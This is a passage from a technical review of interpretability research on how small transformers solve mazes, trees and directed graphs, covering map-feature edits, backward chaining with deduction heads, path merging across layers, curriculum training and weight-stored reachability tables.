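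The same weakness explains why all of Stan's removals failed. A maze without loops has only one route between any two cells, so removing a connection on that route cuts off the target. A useful test needs a maze with an extra connection that the researcher can remove while leaving a route to the target. The prompt for such a maze was too long for Stan, which failed even before any edit, so its removal score is not evidence about whether it would respond to a missing connection. A smaller maze with a loop might avoid the problem, although Stan had never seen a loop in training either.

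### Why adding works better than removing

Terry is therefore the only fair test of the asymmetry. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks may depend more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. This fits how the map is stored, since an absent connection has no feature of its own and leaves only a zero.

The two edits also differ in ways unrelated to how the network uses its map. An added connection appears at every semicolon, perhaps two dozen times, whereas a removal deletes a feature that was active at only one semicolon. A removal also leaves the two cells' tokens in the connection list. If a first-layer head has already copied one cell to the other's position, later layers could recover the connection from there.

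The new paths also differ in difficulty, because adding a connection can only shorten the route to the target and removing one can only lengthen it. After a removal, the network usually has to write more steps, any of which could go wrong, and the detour may lead away from the target for a while. One could separate these explanations by comparing additions and removals whose new paths are equally long, and by adding the feature at just one semicolon.

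In ordinary mazes, each semicolon follows exactly one connection, but adding a feature everywhere makes nearly every semicolon carry two. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common interventions often push a network's activity outside its natural range, and they ask whether explanations based on them still hold for the network in its normal state. Here that concern applies more to the failures than to the successes, because unnatural activity could easily stop a network from finding the new path but is much less likely to lead it along exactly the path that the edited map requires.

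The size of the edit mattered too. In another set of tests, Spies and colleagues set the feature for every added connection to 10, and this mostly worked less well. The feature for the connection between (4,4) and (4,5) reached at most 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so 10 was more than twice Terry's natural maximum and somewhat below Stan's. The low success rates may therefore be partly due to poorly sized edits.

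### The target stays where it was

Changing the map can therefore change the path even when the target stays fixed. This shows that the network uses the map the autoencoder found, which nobody had shown for jirpy's map. Spies and colleagues call the map a world model, meaning a representation that preserves the structure of the maze and affects what the network does.

The experiment also narrows down where the model combines the map with the target. Spies and colleagues made their edits after the first layer, so nothing that layer computed at the target or along the path could reflect the new connection. When the model then reached the same target by a new route, one of the five remaining layers must have combined the edited map with the target. The edits don't show which layer did this, at which token, or by what method, since a search from either the target or the origin would respond to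 the new connection.

Spies and colleagues don't test the reverse edit, which would change a feature for the target and keep the map fixed, and they don't identify such a feature. Their appendix shows other features from both networks, but the most common kind is spread over many tokens and hard to interpret, and they don't label any of them as a target or a path. They mention some features in passing as part of a path representation, but these may not reflect a planned route. At the semicolons, the features can't depend on the target, which comes later in the prompt. After a single layer, a path feature at a later token might only record which cells the network has already written.

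Spies and colleagues also made a useful target feature harder to find by training their main autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer, before the network could have done much with the target. Editing the target's own token would be much like changing the prompt, so the current cell in a later layer would be a better place to edit. They did train autoencoders on Terry's later layers, but only to choose good settings for the ones they analysed.

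With a feature like that, a researcher could edit the map and the target separately in the same maze, then together. In the 3×3 maze with target (2,0), the first edit would switch on the connection between (1,0) and (2,0), and the path should take the shortcut. The second would keep the original map and change the internal target to (2,2), which should turn the path towards (0,2) at the second fork. With both edits, the path should still reach (2,2) by that route, because the shortcut doesn't help it get there. A network that simply follows any connection with an unusually strong feature would take the wrong path under the combined edit. In a model of Manhattan taxi rides, other researchers have since edited position and goal direction separately.

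Nobody seems to have done this experiment on maze transformers yet. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, from April 2026, summarizes interpretability research on them, including the readable map, the adjacency heads and the causal map features, but describes no edit to a target.

A network can also use a map without having a target. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) describes experiments on a language model whose prompts contain moves between the nodes of a grid or a ring. On ring prompts, the researchers added the direction that separates grids from rings to the model's activity. The model then favoured neighbours on the grid, and the change recovered about 45 per cent of the difference between the two kinds of prompt. Adding random directions of the same size had almost no effect. When the researchers patched in activity from the other kind of prompt, late layers also favoured connections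 that were not in the current prompt. These experiments concern which node could come next and involve no destination, so they can't show how a model uses a target to choose between legal moves.

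## Search backwards from the target in a tree-solving model

The experiments on Stan and Terry changed the map but not the target. Researchers have traced how a network uses the target in more detail on trees, a simpler kind of graph. A tree branches out from one node, the root, and its branches never rejoin, so only one path leads from the root to any other node. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to write out the path from the root to a target node. They found that it works backwards from the target towards the root.

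Brinkmann and colleagues trained a model with six layers, one attention head per layer, and 1.2 million parameters, about as many as hallway. The training data were 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes, in which each node has at most two children (nodes directly below it). The prompt lists the tree's 15 edges (connections) in shuffled order, with each parent just before its child, followed by the target and then the root. The target is always a leaf (a node without children), and the root is the origin. They report that the model wrote exactly the right path for 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are more than 10¹⁷ such trees.

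To choose correctly at a fork, the model has to relate the target to the edges in the prompt. In a maze, a model might instead use the target as a compass heading or look up the next step in a table stored in its weights. A heading would be useless here because the node numbers are arbitrary, so node 3 is no more likely to be near node 4 than near node 15. A stored table wouldn't work either, because each tree is different.

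### Climbing one edge per layer

At a fork, the model has to pick the child that leads to the target. Climbing up from the target is easier than searching down each branch, because a node can have two children but only one parent.

Brinkmann and colleagues illustrate the climb on a tree of five nodes. With two more nodes added, both branches are equally long:

```
    0
   / \
  3   4
  |   |
  2   6
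  |   |
  1   5
```

The prompt might list the edges as 2→1, 6→5, 0→4, 3→2, 0→3, 4→6, followed by target 1 and root 0. The root is the last token, so the model predicts the first step from the root's position.

The first-layer head copies each parent in the edge list into the position of the child token that follows it, so in the pair 2→1, the position of 1 holds both ends of the edge. The first layers of Stan and Terry similarly gather the two cells of a connection at its semicolon. The head also copies the target into the root's position and, later, into every position along the path.

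Linear probes confirmed both functions of the first layer. Brinkmann and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses and equals 1 for a perfect probe. Before the first layer, the probes scored only 0.11 for the edge at the child's token and 0.03 for the target at the path position. After it, both scores were 1.00. At the parent's token, the score for the edge reached only 0.19, because the child comes later in the prompt.

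The heads in the later layers do the climbing. Brinkmann and colleagues call them deduction heads. A deduction head takes the node that the previous layer wrote at the path position, finds the edge that leads into that node, and copies over the parent. It is an induction head in reverse, because it continues A B … B with A. In the small tree, the heads write these nodes at the root's position:

| Layer | Target 1 | Target 5 |
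|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the target) | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The correct first step is the last node before the chain reaches the root, which is 3 for target 1 and 4 for target 5. After writing 3, the model starts again at the new position. It copies in target 1 and climbs to 2 and then 3, so the next step is 2.

The model uses one layer to copy the target and five to climb, so it can climb at most five edges. In general, a model with L layers can climb at most L − 1 edges.

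Brinkmann and colleagues also checked this account against the weights of the first two layers. In the first layer, a child's position matches most strongly with the position just before it. For the second, they calculated how strongly a node copied in by the first layer draws the head's attention to each child's token in the edge list, and the result was also consistent with a deduction head. The MLPs made similar calculations intractable for later layers, so the evidence for the rest of the climb comes from experiments.

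The climb produces a chain of nodes, and the model has to output the one directly below its current position. If that position is the root, the chain stops there, because no edge leads into the root and so the next head has nothing to match. If it is further down the path, the chain could run past it. Brinkmann and colleagues observed that the heads' behaviour depends on how close the target is, but they don't explain how the model detects that the chain has gone far enough.

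### Swapping outputs between trees

The researchers tested the climb with causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). It tests a claim about what a component represents, whereas activation patching can show that the component matters. If a head's output represents only one fact about the input, replacing it with the same head's output on any other input that shares that fact should not change the model's behavior.

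The claim is that the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the target. In the small tree with target 1, the head in layer 3 should write node 3. In another tree, the target might be 12, its parent 9, and 9's parent 3, so the head in layer 3 should write 3 there too. If a researcher replaces the head's output in the first tree with its output from the second, the model should still step to 3. If the output also contained other information the model needs about the first tree, such as its target, the swap would damage the prediction.

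The score compares three losses. The loss is lower the more probability a model gives to the correct next node:

share recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is its loss after the swap, and L_random is the loss of a model that assigns every token equal probability. The score is 100 per cent if the swap leaves the loss unchanged and zero if it raises the loss to L_random.

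A model can score high on this scale without using the target. The vocabulary has 35 tokens, so guessing uniformly among them gives a loss of ln 35, or about 3.56. A model that identified the two children at a fork but chose between them at random would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the intact model's loss is close to zero, the random chooser would score about 80 per cent, so only scores well above that are evidence about how the model chooses.

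Brinkmann and colleagues recovered close to 100 per cent for paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the claim still described the first four heads well, but swapping the outputs of the last two made the model confidently wrong. The published graph extends down to −200 per cent, where the correct node would typically get a probability of about 1 in 40,000. The last two heads must therefore do something else on long paths, and swapping their outputs probably brings in details of the wrong tree.

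A high score doesn't prove that a hypothesis is correct. Redwood Research warns that the method can pass an incomplete hypothesis and can't separate two features that always occur together. One of the method's creators later admitted being unsure what its percentages mean, although a figure like 95 per cent would seem to suggest that an explanation was basically correct. A head whose output the model ignores would also score 100 per cent, because replacing that output changes nothing.

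On short paths, however, at least some of the heads must affect the model's choice. Only attention moves information between positions, and this model has one head in each of its six layers, so the path position receives everything about the target and the edges through six head outputs. The model chooses correctly at forks, so those outputs must contain information that identifies the right child. The swaps suggest that the only part of each output that matters is the node it is hypothesized to contain. If so, the information that identifies the right child must be the chain of nodes above the target.

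This argument has a gap because Brinkmann and colleagues swapped one head at a time. Two heads could in principle carry the same extra information, and swapping either one alone would not reveal it. Redwood's full procedure would remove that possibility by making all the permitted replacements at once.

### The target as a starting value

This is strong evidence that the tree model works out the path from the target, at least over short distances. In jirpy, the model might have used the target only to choose between moves it had found in some other way. The tree model finds the correct move through a series of lookups that starts with the target, so without a target the first deduction head would have nothing to look up. For example, target 1 leads to 2 and then 3, while target 5 leads to 6 and then 4.

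The order of the computation also supports this, because the model finds the last steps of the path first. By the time it reaches the node it needs for its first step, it has already passed through every later node on the way to the target. Ivanitskiy's early argument that a maze solver must have solved the maze before its first move is right about this model when the target is within five edges, though it is too strong as a general claim.

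The tree model clearly passes the first of the three tests, because after one layer a probe can read the target perfectly at the position where the model chooses. The evidence on the second test is less direct. The swaps were expected to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, and they did. A more demanding experiment would test for a specific change. If a researcher inserted the first layer's output for target 5 into a run with target 1, the model should step to 4. Replacing node 2 with node 6 one layer later should have the same effect. Brinkmann and colleagues don't report an experiment of this kind, although their account makes the prediction unusually precise.

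The third test, whether the map survives such an edit, would be easy to pass here. The edge list comes before the path in the prompt, so changing the target at the path position would not change the stored edges.

### Paths that are too long to climb

A tree of 16 nodes can contain a path of 15 edges, three times as long as the model can climb. For paths too long to climb, the model uses spare positions in the prompt. These include commas, which carry no information about the tree, and the parents' tokens, which become redundant once the first layer has copied their contents to the children. Brinkmann and colleagues call these reused positions register tokens and found that the model climbs from several of them at once.

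Each register starts from its own node, which depends mostly on the register's position in the prompt. The token at position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6, whatever the tree looks like. It starts from another node if node 6 hasn't yet appeared as a parent, either because its edges come later in the list or because it is a leaf. The target doesn't affect the starting node, because it comes later in the prompt. The registers therefore contain parts of the tree that the model has assembled before it receives the target.

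Suppose the target is nine edges below the root. After layer 4, the path position holds the target and the three nodes above it. If one register happened to start from the highest of those nodes, it now holds the next three nodes up. Copying them to the path position would extend the chain to six edges above the target, and a second register that started there could supply the last three nodes. Two layers of merging could thus replace six more layers of climbing.

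Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe to detect these sub-paths at the register positions after layer 4, and it reached an F1 score of 92.82 per cent. They determined which sub-path each register should contain from the attention patterns, which concentrate almost entirely on one token at a time. The score therefore shows that the nodes a register attends to can still be decoded from that register, but it doesn't independently confirm that the model needs them.

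Patching gives better evidence on that point. At forks, they replaced the registers' activity after layer 4 with activity from another tree and measured the change in the model's scores for the possible next steps. The effect depended on the length of the path:

| Length of path | Effect of replacing the registers |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 edges | None |
| 5 edges | Minimal |
| 6 edges or more | Large |

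The change occurs where the climb up the tree should reach its limit, which is hard to explain unless the model switches from one method to the other. If the computation were diffuse, with no distinct methods, patching the registers would be unlikely to produce such a sharp boundary.

Beyond five edges, the target still starts a chain, but much of the route above that chain comes from pieces that the model computed without the target. The target mainly determines which of those pieces belong to the path. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), who repeated the experiment in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, still list the merging of these partial paths as something that nobody fully understands. The merging also depends partly on luck, since a register is useful only if its starting node lies on the path and connects with what the model has already found.

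### A guess that ignores the target

When climbing and merging both fail, the model uses a heuristic that favours children of the current node that have children of their own. Brinkmann and colleagues call this one-step lookahead, and the heads in layers 5 and 6 carry it out.

The two heads attend to every edge in the list except those that start at the current node. Three effects then combine:

1. Each of these edges lowers the score of its child.
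2. Each of them raises the score of its parent.
3. Each node already on the path lowers its own score.

In the small tree, with the model at the root, the heads attend to 3→2, 2→1, 4→6 and 6→5. If every edge counts equally, nodes 3 and 4 each gain a point as parents and lose nothing, because the heads don't attend to the edges that lead into them. Nodes 2 and 6 each gain one point and lose one. The leaves 1 and 5 each lose a point, and so does the root, because it is already on the path. Nodes 3 and 4 tie for the highest score, so the guess gives no way to choose between them. Changing the target from 1 to 5 doesn't change any of these scores.

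In the original five-node tree, node 4 has no children. The same sums give node 3 a point and node 4 none, so the guess is correct for target 1. The guess would be wrong for target 4, but the climb would find that target because it is only one edge away.

Probes detect this information late in the model. The F1 score for identifying the current node's children was zero after layer 4, 47.88 per cent after layer 5 and 98.20 per cent after layer 6. The scores for identifying whether those children are leaves were zero, 49.71 and 95.76 per cent after the same layers.

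The guess works best on long paths, because they leave few nodes for other branches. A path of 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes. If the two spare nodes hang from different points on the path, both are leaves, and a rule that avoids leaves makes no mistakes until the model is close enough to find the target by climbing. The rule fails only if one spare node hangs from the other, which creates a single fork with two plausible branches. A path of 15 edges uses all 16 nodes, so it has no forks.

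The model's success on very long paths is therefore weak evidence of a long search from the target. Maltoni and Ferrara trained a model with only two layers and no MLPs, which could copy the target and climb only one edge. But it got 54 per cent of whole paths right, presumably with the help of guesses like this one.

Brinkmann and colleagues ran a second scrubbing test that accounted for the additional mechanisms. They kept what the heads in the last two layers took from the children's tokens and from the registers, and swapped the rest. The model kept most of its performance at every path length, which suggests that they haven't missed another important source of information in those two layers. The test doesn't examine how the model merges sub-paths, because they didn't swap the positions that supply them.

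### Where the evidence is narrow

Every target in these trees is a leaf. Climbing from parent to parent should also work from a target halfway down the tree, since that node has a parent too, but the experiments don't test this. The restriction matters more for how the path ends. Because every correct path ends at a leaf, a model could learn to stop whenever it reaches one, without checking whether it is the target. The study therefore gives evidence about how the target determines each step, but little about whether the model also uses the target to decide when to stop.

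The trees also make backward chaining unusually easy. Every node except the root has exactly one parent, and the prompt always names the parent first, so there is only one possible step back from each node. In the 3×3 maze, the route back from (2,0) splits at (0,1) into branches to (0,0) and (0,2). Because maze connections have no direction, a deduction head would find both of these cells, as well as the cell the chain had just left. A maze model that worked backwards would need to follow several branches at once or discard the wrong ones.

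Ma and Sojoudi (2026) similarly argue in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that trees largely remove the need for genuine search. In a general graph, an algorithm may have to remember which nodes it has visited and back out of dead ends. The tree model does neither when it climbs from the target. It computes future steps before it takes the first one, which the AI Safety Camp team would have counted as a sign of search, but it follows a single chain and never compares alternatives.

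The analysis is also limited by edge order. The model trained on shuffled lists, but Brinkmann and colleagues say they analysed only lists in backward order, which begin with the leaves and end at the root. Their first illustration of the attention patterns nevertheless uses a shuffled list, and their preliminary observations suggest that the model handles shuffled lists with similar mechanisms but different registers.

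The order of the edges should hardly matter for the climb from the target, because the path position comes after the whole list and has access to every edge. It matters more for the registers, since a register at position 36 comes after only 12 of the 15 edges. In backward order, the other three are the ones nearest the root. In a shuffled list they could be anywhere, and the register would have access to all three edges of a given three-step climb only 48 per cent of the time. The evidence that the model merges sub-paths may therefore come from conditions that particularly favour merging.

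The original data also had a flaw. Maltoni and Ferrara found that the code always gave a child a higher number than its parent if the parent was off the main path. An edge from a higher number to a lower one therefore showed that the parent was on the path, and a model could have exploited this without following any edges. They also found that the code scored individual tokens, so the 99.7 per cent figure may overstate how often the whole path was right.

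Maltoni and Ferrara removed the flaw, scored complete paths and trained the model again. They also gave each node a single token, where Brinkmann and colleagues had used separate tokens for a node as a parent and as a child. The new model reached 99.9 per cent, and they report that it works the same way. The backward climb is therefore unlikely to have been an accident of one training run or data set, although they inspected the model's activity without repeating the swaps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) also proves that training can produce backward chaining on trees.

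The accuracy of Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer model rose from 54 to 99.7 per cent, after only two passes through the data, when it had to write the path from the leaf up to the root instead of from the root down. The trees were no simpler, but in this direction the model can write each parent as a token and look up the next one from there, so it never has to climb more than one edge at a time. The original task is hard because the model has to do the whole climb internally before it can write the first step. In the six-layer model, the extra layers do this climb.

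A model that could only climb one edge per layer would need 16 layers for a path of 15 edges. If each layer could instead join the paths found so far end to end, the distance covered would double each time, and four doublings would be enough. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) edges ahead, which is nine edges for six layers. Their proof uses a constructed transformer, not a trained one, but other researchers have found trained transformers that search from every node at once.

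## Search from every node at once

Small transformers can learn something close to this doubling scheme. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained them on directed acyclic graphs, in which every edge has a direction, no route leads back to its starting node, and a node can have several parents. The prompt lists the edges in shuffled order, then gives the origin, the target and the origin again, and the model has to name the next node on a path to the target. For example, if the edges are 4→1, 8→3, 3→6, 8→4 and 2→3, the origin is 8 and the target is 6, then the correct answer is 3.

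The analysed model has six layers with one attention head each. Unlike the maze and tree models, it has no causal mask, which would stop each position from receiving information from later ones. The target can therefore affect every position from the first layer on, and experiments are needed to find out where it does.

### How far ahead the model has to look

Distance to the target is a poor measure of difficulty, because a node with only one child leaves no choice, however far away the target is. Saparov and colleagues use a measure called lookahead instead. Let P be the path from the origin to the target, and let S₁, S₂ and so on be the other paths from the origin that share no further nodes with P. Counting lengths in edges, the lookahead is

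L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|).

In the example, the path through 3 and the dead end through 4 both have two edges, so the lookahead is 2. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes lookahead as the number of rounds a breadth-first search needs to determine the next step, where each round extends every branch by one edge.

The researchers generated training graphs in three ways, two of which produced "naïve" graphs and star graphs. For naïve graphs, they put the nodes in a line and gave each one up to four random parents from earlier in the line. These graphs usually have a lookahead of 1 or 2 and almost never more than 6. In star graphs, several chains of equal length extend from the origin, and the target is at the end of one of them.

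Balanced graphs also start from chains of nearly equal length, so a model can't succeed by picking the larger branch, as it often could in mazes and trees. The researchers then added a chain leading into the origin and some extra nodes with several parents or children, because otherwise the origin would always be the only node with no parent, which a model could exploit. They made every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally common.

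They trained a model on each kind of graph, with up to 41 nodes per graph, and a fourth on balanced graphs with lookaheads only up to 12. The table shows how often each model gave a correct next node:

| Trained on | Naïve graphs | Star graphs | Balanced, lookahead 5 | Balanced, lookahead 14 | Balanced, lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 99% | 81% | 26% | 51% | 49% |
| Star | 65% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
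| Balanced, up to 20 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 49% |

The model trained on naïve graphs seems to be guessing once the lookahead reaches 5. A 41-node graph can fit between two and eight branches of that length, so a random choice would be right roughly a quarter of the time. From lookahead 14 on, only two fit, and the model is right about half the time. Its 99 per cent accuracy on naïve graphs is therefore little evidence that it can search. The star-trained model handles long branches but not the irregular connections of naïve graphs. Only the model trained on the full balanced set did well everywhere, with at least 96 per cent accuracy at every lookahead.

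*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that Saparov and colleagues tested star graphs only on models without a causal mask. The perfect score on these graphs therefore doesn't contradict the failures of ordinary next-token training on them.

### Joining paths end to end

Saparov and colleagues propose that the model stores, at each node's token, the set of nodes reachable from that node. In each layer, the token copies the set stored at a node on the edge of its own set and merges the two sets. They call this path merging.

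Take a chain of eight nodes, 1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8. If every merge is as large as possible, the sets grow like this:

| After layer | Stored at node 1 | Stored at node 2 | Stored at node 3 | Stored at node 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 5–6 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 2–4 | 3–5 | 5–7 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 | 5–8 |
| 4 | 1–8 | 2–8 | 3–8 | 5–8 |

In layer 4, for example, node 1's set ends at node 5, so merging it with node 5's set extends it to node 8. After ℓ layers a set can extend 2^(ℓ−1) edges, which is 32 edges for six layers. The tree model would need eight layers to climb this chain.

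### Tracing the computation

To test the proposal, the researchers worked out which attention operations produced each answer. An operation is one position copying from one other position in one layer. With 128 positions and six layers, a single prompt involves 98,304 of them, which is one reason to study a small model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the prompt normally and record the activity, the attention weights and the scores for each possible answer.
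2. In the last layer, set each attention weight at the final position to zero, one at a time. If this lowers the score of the model's answer by more than 0.4, mark the operation as important. Then repeat the test, but raise each weight to the largest value in its row. Raising the weights matters because a head sometimes attends to every position except one and transfers information through the exception.
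3. Change the weights in the earlier layers in the same two ways. Mark the operations that substantially alter either the answer's score or the important attention weights in the last layer.
4. Find out what information each marked operation depends on. To do this, replace one node's number with a number that isn't in the graph, or erase the position information of one token.
5. Link the operations together, starting from the first layer. Keep an operation only if earlier operations could have delivered the information it depends on, and only if its own output has a route to the answer.

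The fourth step also shows where the information is. Attention from position j to position i depends on the dot product qⱼ · kᵢ, where the query qⱼ comes from the receiving position and the key kᵢ from the sending one. Holding earlier attention fixed, the researchers compare qⱼ · kᵢ with q̃ⱼ · kᵢ, where q̃ⱼ is the query from the altered prompt. A large difference means that the receiving position held the altered information and the head used it. Altering only the key tests the sending position. These tests give much better evidence than an attention pattern alone.

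### How much the algorithm explains

The researchers applied this procedure to 2,000 prompts for each model. They counted a prompt as explained if, for every node on the path from the origin to the target, an unbroken series of merges carried information from that node's token to the final position. In the model trained on the full balanced set, path merging explained between 92 and 99 per cent of prompts, depending on the lookahead. In an untrained model, it explained 5 per cent of naïve graphs, 5 per cent of balanced graphs with lookahead 1, and none of the others. The procedure therefore doesn't find the algorithm in just any network.

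The models that fail are a more informative control:

| Model trained on | Correct, lookahead 5 | Explained, lookahead 5 | Correct, lookahead 19 | Explained, lookahead 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve | 26% | 88% | 52% | 67% |
| Balanced, up to 20 | 100% | 98% | 98% | 92% |
| Balanced, up to 12 | 100% | 98% | 50% | 84% |

At lookahead 5, the naïve-trained model was wrong on 74 per cent of prompts, but path merging explained 88 per cent. If the two samples are comparable, the model got at least 62 per cent of all prompts wrong even though the algorithm explained them. So the algorithm can explain a prompt even when the model doesn't find the right branch. The model may have gathered the nodes on the path but failed to use the target to choose between branches, or the merges may have been too weak to determine the answer. The high percentages are good evidence that the successful model merges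 paths, but they don't show how it uses the merged sets to choose a branch.

The merging is also less efficient than in the eight-node chain. In the model trained on the full balanced set, between 69 and 86 per cent of merges joined the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues point out that training does not push the model to merge more efficiently, because six layers are more than it needs for the longest paths in its training data. They think this is why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 works on lookaheads of 13 and 14 but not on much longer ones.

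### Where the target comes in

In its pure form, the algorithm uses the target only to select the child whose stored set contains it. Suppose node 1 of the chain also leads to a second chain, 9→10→…→15. After four layers, node 2 stores 2 to 8 and node 9 stores 9 to 15, whichever node is the target. If the target is 8, the next step from node 1 is node 2, and if it is 15, the next step is node 9.

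The sets can also grow in the other direction, with each node storing the nodes that lead to it. Node 8 would then store the whole route back to node 1, and the target would determine which node's set the model needs. The model trained on the full balanced set seems to work this way. On 100 graphs with lookahead 9, nodes on the path copied mostly from the node one step back in layers 1 and 2, two steps back in layer 3 and four steps back in layer 4. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 12, some layers merged sets in one direction and some in the other, and the researchers suspect the direction depends on the random starting weights.

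They describe the first of these models as searching backwards from the target. This is a little misleading, because nodes all along the path merge backwards, not just the target.

The timing suggests that the early merging doesn't depend on the target. On a path of nine edges, the first node after the origin is eight edges from the target. In layer 1 the model can't yet have computed whether that node leads to the target, but it already merges there. It presumably does the same at nodes on the wrong branches, since it can't yet distinguish them from nodes on the correct path. The analysis can't confirm this directly, because its last step discards any operation that doesn't feed into the answer.

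Saparov and colleagues don't show where the target enters the computation. They report one relevant category of operation, copying from nodes reachable from the origin or the target, but they don't say which layers perform these operations or which of the operations depend on the target's token. Replacing the target's number wouldn't answer this, because it would change the node in the edge list as well as in the question. Erasing the position information of the target's token in the question would be a more specific test. The researchers did this for every token, so their data may already contain the answer.

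Patching would be a more direct test. One could run the same graph with targets 8 and 15 and, at successive layers, replace the activity at the target's token in one run with the activity from the other. If the model uses the target only to select a finished set, the swap should change the answer even in a late layer. If the target guides the merging, a late swap should have less effect. The result would be harder to interpret in a model that merges backwards, because the target's token might hold the route back as well as the target's identity, and the swap would then transfer both.

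A transformer can be built to use the target only at the end. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, the first layer copies the target, the middle layers compute reachable sets without it, and the last layer checks which children of the current node can reach the target. With six layers, this construction can search at most nine edges ahead, less than half as far as the trained model, so it can't be exactly what the trained model does.

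A network can compute reachability without a target. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained networks to report, for every pair of nodes in a graph, whether a path connects them. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this as long as no two connected nodes are more than 3^L edges apart. So finding a map of reachability inside a network is not evidence that the network represents a target.

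### Trouble with larger graphs

Path merging should scale well in theory, but Saparov and colleagues found it harder to train on larger graphs. They gave models with eight layers up to 236 million examples and repeated each run with 14 random starting points. As the maximum graph size rose towards 50 nodes, the share of runs that learned the task fell almost to zero. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, they compared models with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters and found no clear relation between a model's size and the amount of training it needed. Models with a causal mask and rotary positions, which are closer to ordinary language models, had the same difficulty.

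Ye and colleagues offer a possible explanation. When many training graphs contain paths too long for a network's depth, training favours a shortcut that predicts a connection between nodes with many neighbours. Their two-layer models scored almost perfectly on random graphs but close to zero on graphs made of two separate chains. Leaving out graphs with overlong paths led the models to learn the real algorithm. But this doesn't explain the earlier failures very well, because eight layers of path merging could cover 128 edges, and a path in a 50-node graph can have at most 49.

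Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training would not teach larger models to search robustly, but suggested that a curriculum beginning with easy examples might help. Huang, Nickell and colleagues, including Saparov, tested this on pretrained language models in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026). The models had to name the next step of a proof, which is a graph search with facts as nodes and rules as edges. Qwen3-0.6B reached 98 per cent accuracy on lookaheads up to 256 with a curriculum that gradually raised the lookahead, but stayed at about 45 per cent without it.

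Increasing model size also helped. Huang and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's progress to estimate the greatest lookahead the model could ever learn. For Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, the estimates were 51, 82 and 235. The earlier conclusion about scale was therefore too broad, although progress slowed markedly near these limits. The 1.4-billion-parameter model used about 42 per cent of its training budget to get from lookahead 70 to 75.

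The hardest of these problems have only two branches, and the models advanced more slowly when there were more branches. Qwen3-0.6B has far fewer than 256 layers, so it can't be climbing one edge per layer. Path merging would be fast enough, but Huang and colleagues didn't look inside the models to see whether they use it.

### Writing the search out

A model that can write down intermediate steps doesn't have to finish the search before it starts to answer. Saparov and colleagues therefore trained models on depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, then backs up and tries another. Three layers were enough to learn this, but larger graphs again made learning harder, and bigger models needed more computation to reach the same result.

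Backtracking was a separate problem and was easier to fix. A seven-layer model was right 84 per cent of the time when it had to go back one step, but 15 per cent of the time when it had to go back 15 steps. Putting random gaps between the visited nodes in the training examples raised accuracy at 15 steps to 87 per cent, but didn't help with larger graphs.

Rameshkumar and colleagues tested language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 found 99 and 96 per cent of paths on the hard part of an existing benchmark, but the benchmark's graphs have an average lookahead below 2. On new graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800, accuracy dropped abruptly beyond a certain point. Accuracy also fell sharply with length on simple chains, where there is only one possible next step, so at least part of the problem is unrelated to using the target at forks.

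Success at written-out depth-first search wouldn't show that a model uses the target to choose its steps either. Any unvisited child can be the next node, and the target only determines when the search stops. Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers are enough to carry out this search. In their construction, one head in the second layer raises the scores of unvisited children and the other raises the score of the node to back up to. Neither head needs the target.

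## The target as a key to a graph stored in the weights

All the models so far receive the graph's connections in the prompt. If every example uses the same graph, a model can instead learn the connections in training and store them in its weights. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on example paths through one fixed directed graph, then gave them only an origin and a target. Each training sequence lists the origin, the target, the path and an end marker, so the path 2→3→5 becomes "2 5 2 3 5" followed by the marker. In a test, the model might receive "1 5", a pair absent from its training, and have to write a legal path.

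### Two stored tables

Wang and colleagues start from an algorithm that they wrote by hand. It uses two tables of zeros and ones. In the adjacency matrix A, the entry A[i, k] is 1 if an edge leads from node i to node k. In the reachability matrix R, the entry R[t, k] is 1 if some path leads from k to t. At the current node i, with target t, the algorithm picks at random any node k for which

A[i, k] = 1 and R[t, k] = 1.

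The algorithm moves to that node and repeats the process until it reaches the target. Every step is legal and keeps the target reachable. The algorithm never searches, because R already records which nodes can reach which others. It uses the target only to choose which row of R to read.

A transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out this algorithm, they proved, if its vectors are slightly longer than the number of nodes. The head attends to the target and brings in the target's row of R, while the MLP supplies the current node's row of A. To study what training produces, they simplified the model further and fixed all its attention on the target. The probability of moving from i to k is then

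p(k) = exp(W^M[i, k] + W^V[t, k]) / Σ_ℓ exp(W^M[i, ℓ] + W^V[t, ℓ]),

where W^M contains the weights of the MLP and W^V those of the attention head.

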